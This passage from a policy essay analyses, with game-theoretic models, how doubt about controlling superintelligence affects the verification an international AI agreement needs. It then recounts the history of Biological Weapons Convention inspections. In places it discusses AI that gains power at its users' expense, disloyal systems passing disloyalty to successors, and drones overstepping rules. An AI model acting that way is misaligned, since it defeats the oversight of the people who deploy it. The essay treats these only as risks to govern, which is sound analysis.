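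Rivalry also puts a state that keeps a safety margin at a disadvantage. Strategic value is relative, so a state that stops at level 2 to be safe loses ground to one that goes on to level 3. Nobody knows exactly where the safe limit is. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If several governments make honest but imperfect estimates of the safe limit, the one that overestimates it most will go furthest. Haste can also lower the limit, since doing less safety research at each level reduces the chance of control.

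The decline in value could begin without a sudden disaster. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in "Control Inversion", an essay quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that as AI becomes more autonomous, it gives its users less power and takes more for itself. A state might keep formal authority over such a system while depending on it for more and more decisions. If Aguirre is right, the system's value could start to fall well before officials would recognise any loss of control, and they might not notice that it had peaked.

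### Systems under partial control

A weapon can be useful even if its owner cannot fully control it, so a government that doubts an AI weapon would always obey could still want it. Armies, for example, lay mines that may later kill their own soldiers. An AI system that disabled enemy networks but sometimes attacked the wrong ones could be worth having if the damage it did to the enemy outweighed the harm from its mistakes. Aschenbrenner expected armed forces to rely on AI within a few years because any that refused would be outclassed. He gave a drone swarm overstepping its rules of engagement as an example of a limited failure.

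Partial control might also make a threat more frightening. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state could similarly threaten to release an AI system it could not recall. But a threat works only if the state can hold back when its rival gives in. If the system might escape anyway, the rival gains little by giving in and may do better to attack first.

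Partial control preserves much of the value of limited systems but very little of the value of superintelligence, because the failures differ in scale. A weapon that fails locally harms its owner but remains useful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm to both the developer and its rival. A failure on that scale would destroy the owner's gains along with everyone else's.

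### Gambling to avoid defeat

A state that expects to lose may build a system it doubts it can control. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, ending either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A state concerned only with its own survival rates these outcomes as equally bad. Building carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent chance, so the United States builds, even though this endangers all of humanity. An agreement that cut the risk of holding back below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

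The choice also changes if leaders think extinction is worse than defeat. Suppose they consider it three times as bad, and expect a Chinese project to run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. The expected harm from building is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. The expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.24, so they hold back. Leaders have no agreed way to compare extinction with defeat. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of the opposite attitude. They also cite a warning that officials may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they fear falling behind.

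Roussel and colleagues explore such choices with a model of two states. Each can race, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause. Pausing in this model means developing more slowly with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

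*C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *s* is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. *P* is the state's chance of winning if both sides do the same. *B* measures the boost from racing and equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology.

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, two evenly matched states each prefer to pause together if they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state that is far behind is harder to deter. If it has only a 10 per cent chance of winning an equal contest, the threshold rises to about 3.7, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning to 33 per cent. The leader, with a 90 per cent chance, would pause alongside it if it thought losing control was bad at all. In this example, if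 both states think losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader may pause while the laggard races, a result that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

These results show that unequal positions can lead to different choices even when both states fear loss of control equally. The model doesn't cover mixed beliefs, since Roussel and colleagues assign both states the same cost and leave differing beliefs for future work. It also fixes the risk from racing at 15 per cent. A state certain that it could not control superintelligence would face a far worse gamble, and might prefer to lose if it thought the winner could control its own system. If it thought nobody could, it would see no safe way for either side to win.

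### Prestige, profit and power at home

Decision-makers may not weigh gains and losses as the state as a whole would. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party in the United States competes for re-election every four years, which can favour short-term choices that harm the country later. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying behind the idea of a US–Chinese race comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. A company that collects the revenue from a new model but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe has reason to develop it past the point where its value to the country peaks.

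Political leaders may also want the prestige of being first, or power over their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to dominate other states would give the few people directing it a similar advantage at home, making a coup much easier. A ruler might pursue it for that reason even if it made the country less secure. But a ruler who wants to use AI to hold power at home needs to control it as much as a general who wants to use it in war.

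Prestige and profit depend less on control, at least in the short run, because a model can impress the public and attract customers before anyone discovers how it behaves under pressure. But they do depend on publicity, because a model that a government has to hide brings no public prestige, and a company can sell the model's services only by disguising their source. These motives are therefore more likely to keep a state out of an agreement, or to make it leave openly, than to make it cheat in secret.

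### Where the premise holds

The first premise holds best for systems powerful enough that their failure would threaten the state that built them. A government has little strategic reason to build such a system if it doubts that it could control the system and does not expect a rival to build one safely first. For less capable systems, doubts about superintelligence do little to reduce the temptation to cheat.

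The effect of doubt therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Suppose the doubtful government in the table has promised to stop at level 2. Secretly moving to level 3 would raise its expected value from 28 to 57, so it is tempted to cheat even though it would never choose level 4. If the limit were level 3, it would gain nothing by cheating, but the confident government would still want to move to level 4. The higher limit would also allow every state to build systems it could only just control. If the true chance of control at level 3 were 65 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent the doubtful government estimates, a level 3 system's expected value would be about zero, and states could build one without breaking the agreement.

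## How strategic value determines the strictness of verification

The other two premises of the argument from control are that a more valuable system is more tempting to build in secret, and that a stronger temptation requires stricter checks to prevent secret building. A small model makes both links explicit. Nobody can measure what superintelligence would be worth to a state or how much harm losing control of it would do, so the model's numbers are illustrative, and the pattern in its results matters more than the exact figures.

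### Deterring a tempted state

Suppose a state has signed an agreement that forbids a certain system. If compliance counts as zero, the state's temptation to cheat, *G*, is the expected value of the system, calculated as before from the chance of control *p*, the gain *V* and the loss *L*:

*G* = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Inspectors may catch a violation in time, meaning before the system is ready to use. Say they manage this with probability *q*, and that the state then loses the system and suffers a punishment *S*, which could include sanctions and the money wasted on the project. Cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qS* to the state, so the threat of detection deters it when

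*q* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *S*).

If *G* is zero or less, the state has no reason to cheat and needs no checks to deter it.

If *V* is 100, *L* is 300 and *S* is 20, a state that is 90 per cent sure of keeping control has a temptation of 90 − 30 = 60, and inspectors need a 75 per cent chance (60/80) of catching it. If the state is only 80 per cent sure, its temptation falls to 20 and inspectors need a 50 per cent chance. At 75 per cent, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so the required chance of detection is zero.

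These percentages correspond to very different inspection regimes. In the earlier example of an 87-day training run at a declared data centre, one visit on a random day had a 24 per cent chance of finding the run under way. Three visits a year on independently chosen days would raise the chance above 50 per cent, and raising it above 75 per cent would take six. Even these figures overstate the inspectors' chances, because they count visits that come too late and ignore hidden sites.

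The required chance of detection is 83 per cent for a state certain that it can control advanced AI. It falls to 75 per cent if the state is 90 per cent sure, to 50 per cent if it is 80 per cent sure, and to zero if it is 75 per cent sure. Mild doubt therefore does little to relax verification. Nearly all the reduction comes close to the break-even point, *L* / (*V* + *L*), where a rival's guess about the state's beliefs also matters most. If a rival thinks the state is 75 per cent sure when it is really 80 per cent sure, the rival will drop checks that needed a 50 per cent chance of detection.

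The severity of failure matters as much as its likelihood. A state would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of control to be tempted if *L* were 900, but only more than 50 per cent sure if *L* were 100.

The formula also applies to agreements that set limits below superintelligence. In the earlier table of five capability levels, the doubtful government gained 29 by moving secretly from level 2 to level 3. With the same punishment of 20, inspectors enforcing a level 2 limit would need a 59 per cent chance of catching it. If the limit were level 3, the doubtful government would be deterred even with no chance of being caught, but inspectors would need a 68 per cent chance of catching the confident government to deter it.

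Other writers have linked doubt to temptation. *The Pope's Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, discusses "deterrence by betrayal", in which decision-makers who think their AI systems may be disloyal have reason not to use them where the stakes are high. Developers would also hesitate to let AI do their research, since a disloyal system could pass its disloyalty on to a more capable successor. If so, doubt discourages automated AI research, the most likely source of a decisive lead. This supports the second premise but does not show how much checking a given temptation requires.

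How strict verification must be depends partly on the punishment. With a temptation of 60, inspectors need a 92 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating if the punishment is 5, but only 23 per cent if it is 200. If a state caught cheating loses only the forbidden system, nothing short of certain detection will deter it, however small the temptation, because a failed attempt leaves it no worse off. The third premise is therefore incomplete, since the same temptation can require strict or loose checks depending on the punishment.

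Harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of detection, but some detection is still necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a severe punishment they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. If governments believed this threat, fairly weak detection might be enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that they have no reason to believe it, since neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. A state also has to know about a project to sabotage it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the advocates of sabotage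 admit.

### Trust between rivals

The deterrence formula assumes that the state's rival is complying, but a state may be tempted to cheat out of fear as well as ambition. It might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, yet want to build its own if it suspects its rival is already doing so.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, and the rabbit if not. According to an essay in Fortune (2026), US–Chinese competition over AI resembles this game more than a race, and part of the "stag" is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the threat from the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

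Four payoffs determine which game two states are playing. For one of them, let *a* be the payoff if both hold back, *b* if it alone holds back, *c* if it alone races, and *d* if both race. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability *r*, holding back is worth *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* and racing is worth *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d*. When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is at least as great as *b*, holding back is rational if

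*r* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

A state gains *d* − *b* by racing when its rival also races, and loses *a* − *c* by racing when its rival complies. If *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state will race however much it trusts its rival.

The threshold is zero if *b* equals *d*, which happens when superintelligence would ruin everyone, whoever built it. Once its rival is racing, a state is ruined whether or not it joins in, so it gains nothing by racing and can choose without knowing what its rival is doing.

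Doubt about control usually falls short of certainty, so the cases in between are important. Keep *V* at 100 and *L* at 300, and suppose that both states put the same probability *p* on control holding, whichever of them builds the system. Suppose also that a state loses 100 if its rival builds a system and controls it, that both states lose 300 if control fails, and that each has an even chance of finishing first if both race. The payoffs are then

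- both hold back: *a* = 0
- it alone holds back: *b* = −100*p* − 300(1 − *p*)
- it alone races: *c* = 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*)
- both race: *d* = the average of *b* and *c*.

With these payoffs, the confidence a state needs in its rival simplifies to *p* / (3(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of keeping control | Temptation to cheat | Detection needed to deter, if the rival complies | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | Harm to a complying state if its rival builds the system |
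|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 75% | no level is enough | 120 |
| 80% | 20 | 50% | no level is enough | 140 |
| 75% | 0 | none | 100% | 150 |
| 70% | −20 | none | 78% | 160 |
| 50% | −100 | none | 33% | 200 |
| 20% | −220 | none | 8% | 260 |
| 0% | −300 | none | none | 300 |

When both states are more than 75 per cent sure that they could control the system, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants to cheat even if it is certain that the other is complying, so an agreement has to rely on detection and punishment. Just below 75 per cent, neither wants to build the system for its own sake, but either will race if it has even a small suspicion that the other is cheating. A state that is 70 per cent sure of control will hold back only if it is at least 78 per cent confident that its rival is complying. The agreement becomes less fragile as doubt about control grows, and a state that is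 20 per cent sure of control needs only 8 per cent confidence in its rival's compliance.

The table assumes that racing doesn't make control harder, although it probably does. If two states would each have a 50 per cent chance of controlling a system built without competition, but only 40 per cent in a race, the confidence each needs in the other falls from 33 to 17 per cent. If the chance of control in a race were one in three, a state would gain nothing by racing even against a rival that was certain to race.

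### Reassurance and enforcement

Verification for reassurance is checking that lets a state hold back without fear of being overtaken. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, expresses the need for it: restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. The trust threshold gives a value for "enough", and the checks needed to reach it can be modest. Suppose a state needs to be 78 per cent confident in its rival and starts at 70 per cent. If inspectors with a one in three chance of detecting a violation look and find nothing, its confidence rises to

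0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3) = 78 per cent.

A more suspicious state that started at 50 per cent would want inspectors with a 71 per cent chance of detecting a violation. But if it thought its own chance of control was 50 per cent rather than 70, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and it could hold back without inspections.

Reassurance and deterrence depend on different parties' estimates of how likely cheating is to be caught. Secret intelligence, such as reports from an informant inside a rival's laboratory, can reassure a state, but it doesn't deter a rival that doesn't know anyone is watching. Announced inspections may deter a rival that overrates them but give little reassurance to a government that knows how weak they are.

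Verification for enforcement lets a state find and stop a violation that would harm it. Its value depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. Doubt about control makes a violation less likely but more harmful, as the last column of the table shows. If control is 90 per cent likely to succeed, a complying state loses 120 on average when its rival builds the system, mostly because the rival gains an advantage over it. If control is certain to fail, the complying state loses 300.

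When both states doubt that advanced AI can be controlled, they need little or no reassurance about each other. A state that sees a 10 per cent chance of control needs only 4 per cent confidence in its rival. But it still has reason to want enforcement, because it would suffer the full harm if anyone broke the agreement. A government might break it after its engineers reported a breakthrough that changed its mind, or a faction or company might act without its government's approval. Suppose the chance of a violation is 2 per cent and an inspection system would stop half of all violations. The system is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 to a state that thinks control is impossible. For the system to be worth as much to a state that thinks control is 90 per cent likely, the chance of a violation would have to be 5 per cent.

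The third premise holds for deterrence once the punishment is fixed, and doubt also reduces the need for reassurance. Neither result shows that light checks are enough, because a state may want strict checks for enforcement even when nobody is much tempted to cheat. In this example, the harm from a violation rises from 120 to 300, so shared disbelief reduces the value of enforcement only if it cuts the chance of a violation by more than 60 per cent. It might well do so if every government really thought control impossible. Governments would still have to weigh the remaining risk against the secrets that inspections expose.

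People who are deeply pessimistic about control do ask for verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Their argument is that verification would reassure the parties, and it rests on the assumption that governments may not share the institute's pessimism. Someone who thought a single violation could lead to extinction would also want enforcement, however much the governments trusted each other.

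### How published models treat control

Katzke and Futerman come closest to arguing that the danger of superintelligence allows for lighter checks. They argue that states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, and conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They think advocates of racing overestimate the checks required because they assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would take any opportunity to cheat. But loss of control is only one of the three dangers they rely on, so on their account a government confident of control might still hold back for fear of war or a coup. The argument from control relies on loss of control alone, and is best treated as a reconstruction that borrows its last step from them.

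They illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff table in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. As printed, a state that cooperates alone gets 2 and a state that defects alone gets 0. With those numbers, a state should cooperate whatever its rival does, which contradicts their description of the game. Swapping the 2 and the 0 gives the game they describe, with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. To justify cooperating, a state then needs to be only about 11 per cent (one-ninth) confident that its rival will comply.

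Katzke and Futerman add that the confidence needed falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the other two payoffs stay the same, but a wide gap does not guarantee a low threshold. If mutual restraint is still worth 10 and mutual racing 1, but racing alone is worth 9 and being left behind −20, a state needs 95 per cent confidence, although the gap hasn't changed. Their conclusion therefore depends on a race being almost as bad for a state as defeat. Doubt about control helps to make it so, because a state may lose everything even if it wins the race.

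The same danger could also make states more willing to accept inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman expect states to tolerate a relatively high risk of exposing sensitive information because an agreement on superintelligence would bring such large benefits. If they are right, doubt about control could mean that states need less access to verify compliance and will allow more. That would make an agreement easier to reach even if its members chose strict checks to enforce it.

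Katzke and Futerman expect rational states to need little enforcement. They suggest that verification might serve mainly to establish an initial trust that would then sustain itself, though they acknowledge that states might want a strong system to stop malicious actors outside government. Their expectation about states follows if every government is well informed and sees the same dangers. But a government that overestimates its engineers' ability to control advanced AI may still want to cheat, and it is the most likely to do so once the others have lost interest.

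RAND researchers reach a less relaxed conclusion with a different treatment of catastrophe. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the added risk, which can be written *K*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

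(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*,

and in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint can last, if the left-hand side is smaller.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so that the left-hand side is 20. If the shared cost, *K*, is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 40, each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The trust threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *K*, which is 50 per cent here. If the shared cost rises to 200, twice the value of finishing first, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. It keeps falling as the cost grows but never reaches zero.

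The threshold never reaches zero because Abraham and colleagues subtract the shared harm from both countries' payoffs but leave the first mover's advantage intact. A country whose rival accelerates will suffer that harm anyway, so it still prefers to finish first. This assumption is reasonable for many accidents and forms of misuse, which may leave the winner ahead in a damaged world. It fits loss of control over superintelligence badly, because a state that cannot direct its system gains little from finishing first. Some need for reassurance always remains unless failure destroys the first mover's advantage, in which case the threshold can fall to zero.

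Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs robust verification of commitments even when both countries agree that the risks outweigh the rewards. They also examine a game in which the countries choose their pace again each round until AGI arrives. Repetition usually helps cooperation because each side can punish the other later, but AGI would end the game and leave no later round for punishment. If acceleration promises a net gain of 18 when AGI arrives, and each country keeps its chosen pace until then, a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round means that a benefit from restraint of just over 2 a round is enough to make a country hold back. If the chance is 50 per cent, the benefit must exceed 18. Punishing violations after the fact would therefore become less reliable as AGI drew nearer, and timely detection would matter more.

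*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts from a more hostile game. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a first strike makes the situation worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative existential and systemic risks, such as misalignment, misuse and proliferation. In the 2025 RAND model, too, restraint becomes attractive only when the payoffs account for danger.

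In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That requires payoff *a* to be at least as great as payoff *c*, so that a state has nothing to gain by racing against a rival that complies. Doubt about control can produce that result, but so can fear of war or of misuse. If restraint is rational only when the other side also holds back, each state still needs reassurance that the other is doing so. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

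The speed of detection has a central place in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been doing or prevent forbidden uses. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race without catastrophe is worth *U*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *D* is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe and *W* is the chance that the first state to cheat would win it, an agreement is stable when

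*U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* < 1.

Verification works by lowering *W*, a cheater's chance of winning. That chance is little more than even if each state would detect cheating almost at once and respond, but much higher if the cheater could build up a long lead first. With *U* at 1.5 and *D* at 0.1, Aarne and Petrie calculate that the agreement holds as long as *W* is below 74 per cent. They think their chips could plausibly detect violations quickly enough to keep it below that limit. The limit is sensitive to *U*, the value of winning, but greater danger can compensate. With *U* at 2, the limit is again about 74 per cent if *D* is about one in three.

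If *D* is high enough, the agreement is stable however slow detection is. The paper prints this threshold as 1/*U*, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. When *U* is 1.5, the threshold is therefore one in three rather than two in three. *D* covers war and misuse as well as loss of control, so this result is again broader than the argument from control. But if loss of control accounted for most of the danger, the result would closely match that argument, since enough doubt about control would make verification unnecessary.

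Aarne and Petrie reject this result as unrealistic, because a cheater with a very large lead could give up part of it to make its project safer, until cheating was worthwhile again. Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States use a lead this way. This possibility considerably weakens the case for light checks, because the chance of control depends partly on how much time a developer has, and weak verification gives a secret project more time. In the first example, the state that is 75 per cent sure of control needs no checks to deter it. If the absence of checks lets it work slowly enough to become 80 per cent sure, its temptation rises from zero to 20, and inspectors again need a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

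## Why states do not verify each other's work on dangerous biology

No government regularly inspects another's laboratories for work that could cause a biological catastrophe. Almost every state has promised not to make biological weapons, but governments have tried and failed, on and off since 1991, to agree on inspections. They have hardly tried to arrange inspections of civilian research that could release a catastrophic organism. Fear of uncontrollable results played a part in both cases, but in different ways.

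### The American renunciation of 1969

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), the American arsenal held two types of agent for killing people, three for incapacitating them and two for attacking crops. In 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the biological and chemical programmes.

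Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, offered officials three choices on biological weapons that autumn. The first was to keep a full capability, including lethal agents, for deterrence and retaliation (minutes, Nixon Library, 2019). The Office of the Historian's summary of the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, records that the officials wanted a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. Every later attempt at verification has run into the same difficulty in distinguishing the two.

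Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Few governments have come closer to renouncing a weapon because nobody could control it.

But that reason fits the American arsenal badly. Its lethal agents were the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, which do not normally spread from person to person. A change in the wind could spoil an attack with them, but they were very unlikely to start a global epidemic. The programme was not failing either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of effort had finally produced results.

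Nuclear weapons made it easier for Nixon to give up biological ones. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that the United States would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued for renunciation on different grounds. He said biological weapons might give countries that could not afford nuclear ones a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had no interest in showing the world how well they worked.

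In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger conveyed Nixon's order that a committee of senior US officials review the country's biological research every year. The memorandum also stated US support for a British draft treaty banning biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents for hostile purposes. Analysts call its central rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) summarizes the rule as making anything relevant to the Convention illegal unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

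This rule covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but it makes an inspector's job harder. A flask of anthrax bacteria may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what it is for.

The Convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member, at the time including the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without them largely because the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons. The treaty required little more of the United States and might restrain other states, and if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent.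 American officials thought an undetected violation would do them little harm, so they had little reason to press for enforcement.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025), estimate that the whole Soviet effort lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Most other national programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, but fear of an uncontrollable epidemic did not stop them from also working on smallpox and plague, which are contagious.

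In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly said it suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but it had no right to send inspectors, and scientists outside the Soviet Union argued about the cause for more than a decade.

Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* describes this as an admission of something Americans had long known. Cross and Carus write that American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme as the Cold War neared its end, and they quote a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who judged this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Both accounts can be true, since the United States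 had accused Moscow of violations for years without knowing how large they were. The scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

Moscow's reasons for wanting the weapons are still uncertain. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had moved their programme somewhere secret. Ambitious scientists, notably the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, told the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological warfare, and their institutes stood to gain from the funding. Cross and Carus attribute the few large military programmes since 1945 mainly to internal politics, bureaucratic interests and perceived threats. Evidence of a Soviet plan for using the weapons in battle is so sparse that historians have questioned whether one existed.

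A state may build a weapon because an institution wants to work on it, and find a military reason afterwards. Cross and Carus think this happened in several countries, where influential scientists promoted biological weapons with only vague ideas of how an army would use them. This complicates the argument from control, which assumes that states are tempted to cheat because a weapon has strategic value.

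### Inspections in Russia

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw sealed chambers suited to testing aerosols and explosions. At Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, which senior colleagues then denied. The hosts said all the research was defensive. The visitors left convinced it was not, but they had no proof that would have settled the matter publicly.

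The Soviet experts who visited four American sites that December included Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who had believed that the United States was still running a weapons programme. He found no sign of one, and emigrated to the United States the following year. A few days of access had persuaded at least one influential sceptic, after Nixon's public promise had failed to do so for two decades.

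In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a fuller scheme of visits. Inspectors could go to non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow, on terms still to be negotiated. British and American teams inspected Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in Britain and the United States, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer.

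The three governments never agreed on visits to military sites. Moscow insisted on strict reciprocity and wanted to see Western military facilities, including some in other countries. The visits had stopped by the middle of the decade. Russia's main military biological institutes, which Western governments most wanted to see, have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The scheme therefore gave access mostly to places where weapons work had ended or might never have occurred.

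### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the Convention were meanwhile trying to write inspections into the treaty itself. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible measures. The group examined 21, from satellite surveillance to continuous on-site monitoring, and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995.

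The 2001 draft protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators at short notice if another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American negotiators argued that it would rarely catch a determined cheater but would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk. The talks collapsed, and at the end of the year the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

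The United States took most of the blame, although other governments also had objections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes. Several developing countries wanted Western governments to stop blocking sales of biological equipment to treaty members, but Western governments refused to give up the power to block them.

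A September 2001 report in *The New York Times* showed more clearly what biodefence secrecy might protect. The newspaper reported that one American agency had built a small germ plant from equipment bought on the open market, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. In another project, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered the work defensive and therefore legal. A foreign inspector might well have disagreed, and Washington would not have accepted the same explanation from Moscow. The germ plant also supported the American case against the protocol, since inspectors who visited mainly declared sites could easily miss a plant that size.

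### The working group since 2022

For two decades after the protocol failed, members of the Convention did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the treaty, including "compliance and verification". The United States had proposed such a group, as CBW Events reported at the time.

Another change in American policy seemed possible in September 2025, when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* contrasted the speech with more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software could help member states compare and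 interpret information they already share, but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

When the working group met in February 2026, the United States proposed that any future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August, American diplomats also questioned the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had also raised objections in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any of these governments can block the result.

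By the end of August, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. But delegations can withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if they do not accept the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

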